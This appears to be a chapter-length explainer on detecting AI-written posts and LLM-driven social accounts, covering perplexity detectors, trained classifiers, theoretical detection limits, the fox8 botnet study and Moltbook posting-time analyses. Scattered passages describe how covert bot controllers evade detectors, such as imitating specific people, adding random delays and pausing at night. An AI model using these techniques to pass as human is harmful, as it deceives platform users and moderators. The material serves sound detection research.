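An LLM produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program picks one, usually from among the likelier ones. Anyone can also run a finished text through a model and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. *Perplexity* condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens,

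perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens)

where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. LLM output tends to have low perplexity, since it consists of tokens that one model rated as likely, and similar models rate them much alike.

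Text on some subjects is harder to predict, whoever writes it, so later detectors compare a passage with alternatives. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a passage and checks whether each one makes it less probable. Nearly every change makes LLM output less probable, while changes to human text can make it more or less probable. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar estimate from the model's probabilities without rewriting the passage. Binoculars uses two related models. It divides the text's perplexity under the first by a measure of how surprising the second's predictions are to the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so its effect roughly cancels out.

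All of these methods are less reliable when people write predictably. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. ChatGPT's edits made the essays look more human because people writing in a second language may stick to common words and familiar constructions, which have low perplexity.

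Schnell compares this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination. Those detectors were almost perfect and showed no bias against non-native speakers. He sees no contradiction, because there is no single distribution of human writing and an error rate applies only to the kind of writers and texts it was measured on. This is a problem for anyone who wants to run a detector over a whole social network, where schoolchildren, lawyers and people posting in their third language all write differently.

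### Learning from labelled texts

To build a trained detector, researchers fit a classifier to texts labeled as human or AI. Some classifiers use hand-designed features, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. More often now, researchers fine-tune a small pretrained language model to distinguish the two kinds of text.

Trained detectors usually beat predictability measures on text that resembles their training data. But like the bot classifiers that Hays and colleagues examined, they can score well by learning accidental differences between the human and AI texts, such as topic. Researchers reduce this risk with paired data, in which an LLM writes a text on the same subject and of about the same length as each human text, so that the main difference within each pair is the writer.

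### Why short posts are hard

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it is unreliable for short texts. If tokens were independent, the estimate from a 15-token reply would be about four and a half times as noisy as the estimate from a 300-token essay, and one unusual surname could decide the result. A short post may also contain nothing to detect. If a person and an LLM both congratulate a friend by writing "well done", no method can tell the two posts apart.

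The makers of early detectors knew this and set minimum lengths. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, required 1,000 characters on its website, and GPTZero, a commercial rival, required 250. Ordinary tweets at the time were limited to 280 characters. Researchers now have test collections of short posts. One of them, *MultiSocial*, has short, noisy posts from five platforms in 22 languages, and *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) includes it among its more challenging benchmarks.

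### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, researchers at Indiana University, where Botometer originated, were able to test detectors on LLM-driven accounts in real use. ChatGPT refused improper requests with a stock apology that often contained the words "as an AI language model", and careless controllers let their software tweet it. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 were probably people who had posted or retweeted something ChatGPT wrote.

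Among the other accounts, Yang and Menczer kept seeing links to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets but took their articles from real ones such as Vox and Forbes. All three sites were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. Of the accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group "fox8" after one of them.

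Individually, the accounts were fairly convincing. Most were more than seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets. They replied, retweeted and posted selfies, which the controller had taken from other people's pages on Instagram and elsewhere. As a group they looked less natural, since each followed about 13 of the others and they mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer also sorted 1,205 of the accidental tweets by the request that seemed to have prompted them. About 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful, and 12% came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn that these shares don't describe the botnet's ordinary output, because harmful requests are most likely to produce a refusal.

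Botometer caught almost none of the 1,140 accounts, and the text detectors did little better at first. When Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one long text, OpenAI's detector scored most of them near zero, meaning human. GPTZero scored everything near zero, including the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. Yang and Menczer then found a way around the length limit on OpenAI's website and scored each tweet separately. The self-identifying tweets got very high scores, and the scores of the rest were spread over the whole range.

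Since the individual scores carried some information, the researchers averaged them for each account and compared the botnet with 1,140 human accounts from older collections. The bots averaged 57.7 and the people 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 gave the best F1, a measure that combines precision and catch rate, at 0.84 out of 1. However, the people's averages varied much more than the bots' (standard deviations of 9.7 and 2.6). If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the cut-off catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about a third of the people.

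Yang and Menczer's test on ordinary accounts supported this. They drew 4,000 accounts from a random sample of tweets posted in May 2023, and 1,986 had at least one usable English tweet. The cut-off flagged 815 of these (41%), though they believed LLM-driven accounts were still rare at the time. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could firmly attribute to an LLM. Many of the false positives had posted only one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60, higher than the average bot.

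### Training on imitations of real people

OpenAI later withdrew its detector because it was not reliable enough. Three years after the fox8 study, Menczer and a partly new team published *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026), which used better training data. They point out that most AI text in existing collections comes from generic instructions, such as to reword a real post. Someone running a convincing account would more likely have the LLM imitate a particular sort of person in a particular conversation, so the team generated its training text that way.

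They took conversations from before November 2018 on 20 Reddit boards, and from 16 public Telegram chats exported in April 2025. The conversations cover 17 languages, including Arabic, Catalan, Korean and Ukrainian. They sampled up to 200 people from each board or chat who had joined at least 15 threads, and set aside each person's more recent threads. An LLM then used up to ten of the older threads to write a short description of each person, with the languages they used and the topics they liked and disliked.

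A second LLM then received this description and one of the recent threads, and wrote a message for the point where the real person had replied. In half the set-ups it also received the five older threads most like the current one, so it could copy how the person wrote. Trokhymovych and colleagues told it to match the length of the original. Afterwards they replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks, which are common signs of LLM text, unless the person being imitated also used them. They ran this with two models, Google's small Gemma 3n and Alibaba's much larger Qwen3. This produced 263,594 pairs from 73,521 real messages by 6,326 people.

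On these pairs they trained one classifier with hand-designed linguistic features and three based on pretrained language models. They kept the people in the test data separate from those in the training data. For an outside test they used the fox8 accounts and the matching human ones, which none of the detectors had seen. They scored single posts, and also whole accounts by averaging the scores of their posts. The AUCs for most of the detectors were:

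| Detector | Imitation data, one post | fox8, one post | fox8, whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars (predictability) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other social media data | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Linguistic features, trained on the imitations | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
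| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| mBERT, trained on the imitations | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On single posts from real bots, the predictability detectors were close to guessing. Two detectors trained on other collections also did poorly on fox8 posts. The one trained on MultiSocial scored 0.97 on that collection but 0.58 on fox8, and OSM-Det scored 0.999 on AIGTBench, the English collection it was trained on, but 0.62 on fox8. Training on the imitations helped, but an AUC of 0.72 is still too low to judge anyone by one post. Averaging over an account's posts helped more, and the mBERT model reached about 0.97 with only 20 posts per account.

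Wang and colleagues use the same effect in TRACE-Bot, which feeds the mean, spread and extremes of an account's text scores into its account classifier.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that XLM-RoBERTa's AUC rose from 0.92 for posts under 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150. It was slightly lower on messages written by Qwen3 (0.96) than on those written by the smaller Gemma 3n (0.98). The AUC of the predictability detectors fell more with the larger model, with Binoculars dropping from 0.73 to 0.61. Giving the writing model the person's older threads lowered XLM-RoBERTa's AUC from 0.99 to 0.95. Language made little difference except in Chinese, where no detector did well and XLM-RoBERTa's AUC was 0.73.

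The account-level result on fox8 probably overstates how well detection would work on present-day accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the fox8 bots date from 2023 and that researchers found them only because they revealed themselves, so a more careful controller with a newer model would be harder to catch. All 1,140 bots also seem to have had one controller, so in a sense the test contains only one example of an LLM-driven operation. The human tweets predate ChatGPT, so none were edited with it, as many people's posts now are. The three language-model classifiers scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on whole accounts, but their results on the imitation data gave no reason to pick mBERT in advance.

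The test also leaves out controllers who fine-tune a model on one person's messages, a practice Trokhymovych and colleagues consider too expensive to be common. Their human texts come from popular boards and chats, and some of the Telegram messages may be automated. They advise human review before banning accounts based on these scores.

### A ceiling on every detector

Detectors might improve until a single post is enough to identify AI text, but whether they can depends on how much human and AI text overlap. If we could list every possible post with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that an LLM would, the *total variation distance*, or TV, would be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities. It is 0 if people and LLMs write every post equally often, and 1 if no post could come from both.

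At any threshold, a detector's catch rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, it catches at most 25% of AI posts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, added up this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 and obtained a ceiling on the AUC of any detector, however clever:

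AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.68. Reaching an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. Catching 90% of AI posts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The ceiling holds for any two sources of text. The pessimism comes from the further assumption that better LLMs imitate people more closely and so reduce TV. Nobody can measure TV for real text directly, because there are far too many possible posts, so Sadasivan and colleagues offer indirect evidence. In one experiment, they generated artificial three-token texts from known probabilities and found that larger neural networks learned to match them more closely. In the other, they compared the four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text it was meant to imitate. To make the calculation possible, they sorted the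 whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, and they found that the distance was smaller for larger models.

Neither experiment comes very close to an AI persona. Sorting words into five groups can hide differences between texts but can't create them, so the true distance might be much larger than the estimate and may not fall when the estimate does. GPT-2 also only continued text, whereas companies now train chat models to be polite and helpful, which makes their style less like the average person's online. For example, Goyal and colleagues could easily tell text by Moltbook's agents from text by Reddit's users.

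The ceiling also means that any AUC a detector achieves sets a minimum for TV. XLM-RoBERTa's 0.97 on the imitation data implies a TV of about 0.75 or more between the imitations and the real messages. The imitations in that collection were therefore still far from matching the real messages, even though the models were instructed to write like specific people. But Qwen3 and Gemma 3n date from 2025, and a controller can now use stronger models.

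### Adding up many posts

Even a small TV need not protect an account that posts a lot. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that the ceiling is too gloomy for cases such as a suspected Twitter bot, where the investigator has many posts to go on. If TV for one post is δ, there must be some set of posts that LLMs write more often than people do, by exactly δ. Call these "typical" posts. Over n posts, an investigator can count the typical ones and flag the account if their share is above the midpoint between the human and AI rates. A standard result on averages, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of a mistake in either direction to exp(−nδ²/2), which gives

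TV over n posts ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−nδ²/2)

For large n, the right-hand side approaches 1 as long as δ is not zero. With δ = 0.2, the figures are as follows:

| Posts | TV, at least | AUC of the best detector, by Chakraborty and colleagues' formula | AUC of the best detector, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The two AUC columns differ because Chakraborty and colleagues put the new TV into Sadasivan's formula and assume the best detector always reaches the resulting ceiling. Their proof shows only that it reaches the limit at one threshold, while reaching the ceiling would require this at every threshold. The proof therefore guarantees only an AUC of at least (1 + TV)/2. For 200 posts, the correction makes little difference.

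The guarantee is weak at 50 posts, but the achievable AUC is often much higher. For example, if 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have a certain trait, and the two kinds of post are otherwise identical, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. Counting the trait over 50 independent posts then gives an AUC of about 0.98. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments on news articles and Wikipedia passages, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two.

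The table assumes that an account's posts are independent, as if the account drew each one afresh from everything that people, or LLMs, might write. Real accounts return to the same subjects and phrases. Chakraborty and colleagues deal with this by sorting the posts into groups that depend on each other, such as posts on one topic. A number ρ expresses how far the earlier posts in a group determine what to expect of the next, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If a group has g posts, the guarantee becomes

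TV over n posts ≥ 1 − 4 × exp(−2(nδ/2 − S)²/n)

where S is the sum of (g − 1)ρ over all the groups, and nδ/2 has to be larger than S. Suppose that all of an account's posts form one group and δ is again 0.2. With ρ = 0.05, it takes about 940 posts to guarantee what 200 independent ones did. Once ρ reaches about 0.1, the formula guarantees nothing for any number of posts. Detection may still work in that case, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

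The formula doesn't fully capture why dependence matters. An account's posts are alike partly because its writer has a style, and reading more of them gives a better estimate of that style, but a detector can still misclassify it. If a person's flat, predictable English is mistaken for AI text, averaging over another 200 of their posts will make the detector more confident in the same mistake. The fox8 data suggest that this happens, since the averages for people still varied widely after Yang and Menczer had combined each account's tweets.

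Trokhymovych and colleagues' results allow a rough check of how much combining an account's posts improves detection. If scores followed bell curves and posts were independent, an AUC of 0.72 for one post would rise to about 0.995 for 20. They measured about 0.97 for 20 posts and 0.99 using all the posts. Most of the predicted gain appeared, but in that test account-level errors did not disappear as they would if posts were independent.

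### AI text and AI accounts

AI personas tend to write enough to give a detector plenty of evidence, and the average Chirper.ai agent has posted far more than 200 times. In the five Moltbook boards that Goyal and colleagues studied, the average agent wrote 14.8 posts and comments in two weeks, against 2.3 for the average Reddit user, but 42% of the agents wrote only one post or comment. The busiest 1% of authors produced nearly half of the text. A detector that needs 50 posts per account could therefore judge most of what a visitor sees but not most of the accounts. An agent's posts are also far from independent, since each agent works from a fixed description. Goyal and colleagues found individual agents easier to tell apart by their writing than individual Reddit users, which also matters for linking several accounts to one controller.

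A larger difficulty is that a text detector, at its best, identifies who or what wrote the words. On a human platform before 2022, that came close to identifying the account. Now the two often differ:

| Situation | Who decides to post | Who writes the words | What a good text detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI persona posts unprompted | Software | LLM | AI |
| An owner tells an agent what to post about | Person | LLM | AI |
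| An owner types a post and submits it as the agent | Person | Person | Human |
| A person has an LLM translate or polish their own posts | Person | Both | AI or human, depending on how much changed |

The question in the last row has no clear answer, even for someone who watched the post being written. Schnell notes that "AI-generated" could mean, among other things, that a model supplied any of the words, most of them, or the main idea. A person might supply the argument and rewrite every paragraph of a machine's draft, and reasonable rules could differ on whether the result counts. Whoever labels the training data has to choose a definition, and the classifier learns that definition. Schnell also distinguishes four claims involved in moving from a score to an accusation: that the text resembles LLM output, that it came from an LLM, that a particular person used an LLM to produce it, and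 that doing so broke a rule. The text alone supports at most the first two.

On Moltbook, where all the writing is meant to come from AI, a detector would be most useful for finding human text. *On Moltbook* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, quotes an MIT Technology Review report that people posing as bots wrote many of the comments that went viral. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* reaches a similar conclusion using the company's own detector, which classified most of the posts as AI-written. The few it classified as human drew a disproportionate share of the discussion. This is plausible, though the sample is small, GPTZero sells the detector, and there was no independent record of who had written the posts. The method also covers only the third row of the table, since an owner who leaves the writing to the LLM will get past any text detector.

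On mixed platforms the opposite confusion arises, because real people also post LLM-written text. Take again the service whose 40,000 supposedly human accounts include 2,000 covert AI ones. Suppose that one in ten of the 38,000 real people routinely has an LLM rewrite their posts, and that a text detector recognises LLM-written text perfectly. It flags all 2,000 covert accounts and also 3,800 people, so only about a third of the flagged accounts are covert AI accounts. Neither a better text detector nor a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal that an LLM's developer adds to its output, would raise that share, because the 3,800 people's posts are also LLM-written and would carry the watermark too.

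## Posting times as evidence

A text detector can at best show who wrote a post's text. Posting times bear more directly on who decided to post, because people post when something occurs to them, whereas a program's code determines when it posts. Timestamps are easy to collect, since most platforms publish one with every post.

### Too regular, too fast, no sleep

On human platforms, researchers looked for accounts that posted at hours or speeds no person would keep. Zhang and Paxson (2011), in *Detecting and Analyzing Automated Activity on Twitter*, identified automated accounts using only the public timestamps of their tweets. Over months, a person's tweets fall on every minute of the hour about equally often, while many bots run as cron jobs, which are scheduled tasks that start at fixed times. *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), a study of spam that drowned out political protest on Twitter,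 reports spikes at 5 minutes past the hour in a Russian campaign and at 15 minutes past in a Mexican one. Both campaigns sent most of their spam at the hours when ordinary users tweeted most, so the automation showed in the minutes but not in the hourly counts.

Bots that don't follow human daily rhythms are easier to spot, because people sleep. Discover's *Statistics catch twitter bots in the act* quotes a study in which personal accounts became more active through the day and peaked at 9pm, professionally managed accounts were active during office hours, and bots peaked at all sorts of times. Posting times are hard to interpret without knowing the user's time zone, so Kates, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *The Times They Are Rarely A-Changin'*, built hourly baselines from the histories of about 25,000 Twitter users in six time zones.

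For *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) collected every Italian-language retweet from two weeks of June 2018, nearly 10 million, and kept the 63,762 accounts that retweeted between 2 and 50 times a day, a normal human rate. They plotted the time of each retweet against the time of the original tweet. Ordinary users mostly retweeted after a short delay and in no clear pattern. Speed was the clearest sign of a bot. Some suspicious accounts retweeted almost everything within seconds, and others worked in sessions of equal length with equal breaks. A program then grouped accounts with similar retweet times and treated large, dense groups as bots, assuming that people's habits vary too much to form such groups. On about 1,000 accounts that the team had labelled by hand, half of them bots, the program reached an F1 of 0.87, against at most 0.76 for rival methods.

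The best-known work in this line, *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), uses the order of an account's actions and ignores their times. It writes each account's history as a string of letters, called "digital DNA", with A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet, and then looks for the longest sequence that many accounts share. (TRACE-Bot compresses strings of the same kind.) The bots studied included 991 accounts that had promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Individually, these accounts looked human, with stolen photographs, thousands of followers and a few tweets a day, mostly quotations. But whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes, and hundreds of accounts shared long identical sequences, while real people's accounts shared hardly any.

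In a mixture of these 991 bots and 942 people, the method caught 963 of the bots and wrongly flagged 18 of the people. A classifier that judged each account separately, partly by its tweeting times, caught 169 of the bots. Bots made up 98% of the accounts the method flagged, but with the same error rates that share would be about 34% if only 1% of all accounts were bots.

### Reading a schedule as autonomy

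Moltbook is meant for AI accounts, so nonstop posting at machine speed is expected there. *The Moltbook Illusion*, by Ning Li of Tsinghua University, instead uses posting times to look for accounts prompted by humans. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, called its heartbeat, and in the site's first days Moltbook instructed agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but its owner can prompt a post at any time, which makes the intervals less regular. Li therefore treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting.

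The measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts is their standard deviation divided by their mean, so it is 0 if all the gaps are equal. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, and its owner orders an extra post half an hour after one of these. The gaps are 4, 4, 4, 0.5 and 3.5 hours. Their mean is 3.2 hours and their standard deviation is 1.36 hours, so the coefficient is 0.43. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, so this agent counts as autonomous although a person ordered one of its six posts.

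Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts from the site's launch to 10 February 2026 and calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. Li left out comments because agents can reply immediately when another account mentions them, and because four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments would have distorted the results.

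### What makes an agent look irregular

If an account posts at random at a constant average rate, the gaps between its posts follow an exponential distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution equals its mean, so the coefficient of variation is 1.0. An account above Li's upper threshold has posts more bunched than chance alone would tend to make them, and an owner's prompts are only one possible cause.

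Agents can visit the site without posting. If an agent posts at each check with probability p, independently of the others, its coefficient of variation is the square root of 1 − p. It scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three in four checks. The table shows how Li's thresholds classify some simple cases. A person intervenes only in the second case.

| Behaviour | Coefficient | Li's category |
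|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
| The same, with one prompted post among six | 0.43 | Autonomous |
| Posts at half of its checks | 0.71 | In between |
| Posts at one check in ten | 0.95 | In between |
| Posts at every check for ten days, with a 44-hour outage in the middle | 1.09 | Human-influenced |
| Posts at every check, for two days every four hours and then for two days every half hour | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

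The last case is close to what Moltbook told its agents to do. *Form Without Function* uses archived copies of the instruction files to date a change in the schedule, from checks every four hours to checks every half hour. It places the change on 5 February, several days before Li's data ends, but Li treats four hours as the schedule throughout. The change may help to explain why the "autonomous" accounts in Li's study posted a median of 11.3 times a day, when a four-hour schedule allows about six checks. Some may have been on the new schedule, and the owners of others may have set their own schedules.

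Owners can design agents to post irregularly. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each about 400 times, or roughly every 25 minutes. They also wrote posting habits into the files that set the agents' personalities, and told one agent, Oracle, to speak rarely. An agent like Oracle would post irregularly with nobody prompting it at the time.

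*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of how Moltbook's agents describe their own workings, lists more mundane causes of irregular posting. An agent may act off schedule because another account mentioned it or because it is retrying after hitting the site's rate limit. It may fall silent because someone shut the laptop or the owner's paid tokens ran out. Lewis accepts that no person would post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week, so regularity can establish that an account is automated, but irregularity is much weaker evidence that a person is posting.

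Classifying accounts with few posts adds errors in the other direction. Five posts give only four gaps, and an account that posts five times at random has a 13% to 20% chance of scoring below 0.5, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. With ten posts the chance is about 3% or less. Li does not report how many of the 1,510 "autonomous" accounts had close to the minimum number of posts.

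The result also depends on how long the researcher watches. An earlier version of the study covered ten days. When it was extended to fourteen, accounts that had looked regular no longer did, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. Newly arrived accounts then raised it by 4.6 points.

### Who started the viral themes

Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Li examined whether agents had come up with these things unprompted. For each of six themes, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, and looked up its author's timing category. Li also compared each theme's share of posts before and after a platform shutdown at the start of February, assuming that content which depended on people would fade once they had to reconnect their agents.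 Li classed a theme as probably human-seeded if its first poster scored above 1.0 or its share fell by more than half.

| Theme | Timing of first poster | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, the religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
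| Anti-human manifestos | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret AI languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first posters had a timing category. Since 15.3% of all classified accounts were autonomous, four drawn at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

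The falls in share are no better as evidence. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions to agents, yet posts using it declined more than posts on three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. By Li's numerical rule, it would count as human-seeded too. Li's explanation is that the shutdown temporarily disrupted the site's suggestions. A simpler explanation is that the mix of posts changed. Promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total and casual social posts fell by 60%, which would shrink the share of most early themes regardless of who started them.

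Li traces the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it the sort of thing a person would have composed with care. An LLM can easily write such a post, though. Li's example appears to be by Dominus, one of the agents whose timestamps Lewis examined in a public dataset. That night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software submitted at least some of what Dominus posted. Dominus's owner may still have asked for a post on error correction, but the timestamps can't show whether that happened.

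### The shutdown as a check

Li had hoped to confirm the timing categories with the content of posts, such as promotional language or text that reads like a completed task, and with the X account of each agent's owner, such as whether it had any followers. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the three signals capture different sides of human influence. That is possible, but the result would be the same if timing mostly reflected schedules and hardware.

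After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset the agents' credentials, so owners had to reconnect them by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall, and infers that human-operated agents came back first.

The comparison has several problems. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li gives elsewhere for the same category, and the difference is much smaller against the larger figure. Li also says that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the four days after it, because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before other owners had reconfigured their agents. The two percentages can both be right, since one covers six hours and the other four days, but the two explanations contradict each other. If Moltbook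 reset every credential, every agent had to wait for its owner, and how soon it returned depended on when the owner noticed.

The test is also partly circular. An account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a gap of about two days between posts, and one such gap can push an otherwise regular agent above 1.0, as the table of examples shows. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the outage. Accounts that first posted after the restart have no such gap, so they are more likely to look autonomous, and they probably made up a growing share of the site in the following days.

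It isn't clear when the site was down. Li dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is 68 hours, but gives its length as 44 hours. The January date could be a slip, since a start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction, would fit 44 hours. But Li also used the January date to divide the data into "before" and "after". Both versions of the shutdown include 2 February, yet Li counts 101 comments from the four busiest commenters on that day. Lewis quotes a post from the same day, and *Form Without Function* records a spike in activity on 1 and 2 February. Either the site was only partly down or some of the dates are wrong. Li, who went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, warns that errors may remain.

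### Automated, scheduled, autonomous

The more basic difficulty is the lack of ground truth. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the agents' prompts. Li acknowledges this and suggests experiments in which researchers know which agents a person is prompting. Wilson and colleagues' set-up would suit this well. They could have sent their thirteen agents extra orders at recorded times and checked how often the coefficient detected them, but they were studying what the agents wrote and did not test timing.

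Without such a test, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same trait. *Form Without Function* calculates the coefficient of variation for the 100 busiest accounts still active in early March, using posts and comments together. It finds 99 of them irregular, with coefficients above 0.7, and treats this as a sign of automation. The accounts act in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, and about a quarter of all gaps in the sample were shorter than a second. The gaps are also much more concentrated near zero than the exponential distribution that random posting would produce. Li's figures cover only posts, so the two sets of coefficients aren't directly comparable, but irregular timing clearly doesn't imply that a person is posting.

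Lewis uses speed in a similar way to rule out human puppeteers. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them within five seconds of the one before. Some pairs of comments, each over 500 characters long, arrived a few milliseconds apart. Nobody typing into the site could post that fast, but a person could have had a program submit a batch of texts, or told the agent what to argue and let it write the comments.

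Speed and regularity both show that software is operating the account, which was already expected on Moltbook. Whether the agent acts on its own is a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules, and that some owners leave their agents much more latitude than others. Timing can at best reveal an owner who intervenes live. If an owner writes "promote my coin at every check" into the file beforehand, the account will still score as fully autonomous. This may have happened in Li's data, where a cluster of 156 posts about minting a token named CLAW came mostly from accounts classified as autonomous.

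Some later researchers have been more cautious. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 3,479 Moltbook authors over 15 days in April and May. The busiest posted every 3.4 minutes on average. Cha and Kim treat such volume as evidence of automation but decline to sort accounts into bots and people.

### When the company sets the schedule

On a service like Chirper.ai, where the company's own software runs the personas, regular posting comes from the company's scheduler and isn't evidence about the person who wrote the character. The company doesn't need a coefficient of variation, because it can check whether each post matches a run that its software started. A post that doesn't match came from somewhere else, perhaps from a person using stolen credentials. This check works from an account's first post, so the company, unlike Li, doesn't have to exclude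 the quiet majority of accounts.

Moltbook could do something similar, though less reliably. Its agents fetch an instruction file from its server at each scheduled check, so a post with no recent fetch would stand out if the company can link the request to the account. A post would not stand out if the owner had just told the agent to check Moltbook, because that visit begins with the same fetch.

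Outside researchers can't see any of these records, but they could get more information from timestamps than the coefficient gives. Consider an agent that checks the site every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time. The gaps between its posts are 4, 8, 12 or more hours, and its coefficient is 0.87, so Li's method can't classify it. But every post falls at the same few minutes past the hour, as the Russian and Mexican spam did. A test for a fixed schedule with missed slots would detect the agent, and would also identify any posts made between slots. The test would stop working if the company or owner added a random delay to each check. This is easy to do, and a designer might want it anyway to make a persona seem less mechanical.

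On mixed platforms, the older signs still apply to accounts that claim to be human. An account that answers within seconds at every hour of the day, for weeks, is probably software. A careful controller can avoid this pattern by having the program wait a few minutes before answering and stop at night. Many people and businesses use scheduling tools to publish at exactly nine o'clock, so a test for regular posting times would flag them too.

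## Detecting accounts that act together

Comparing accounts with one another can reveal that they act together, even if each looks ordinary by itself. Scheduling software explains why one account posts at exactly nine o'clock every morning, but not why two hundred accounts post the same link at nine. To make such comparisons, Mazza and colleagues grouped accounts by retweet times, and Cresci and colleagues looked for shared sequences of actions.

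Platform companies mostly wrote their rules on coordination with fake accounts in mind. In 2018 Facebook defined "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as groups working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, and in 2019 it made fake accounts central to the definition. On a service that offers AI personas, invented identities are part of the product, so the case against a group of accounts has to rest more on their coordination. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys 125 studies and finds little agreement on what coordination is. Its own definition, two or more actors carrying out activities to achieve goals, is broad enough to include a boycott or a protest movement. Investigators also have to infer the goals, since they can observe only the activities.

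### The standard method

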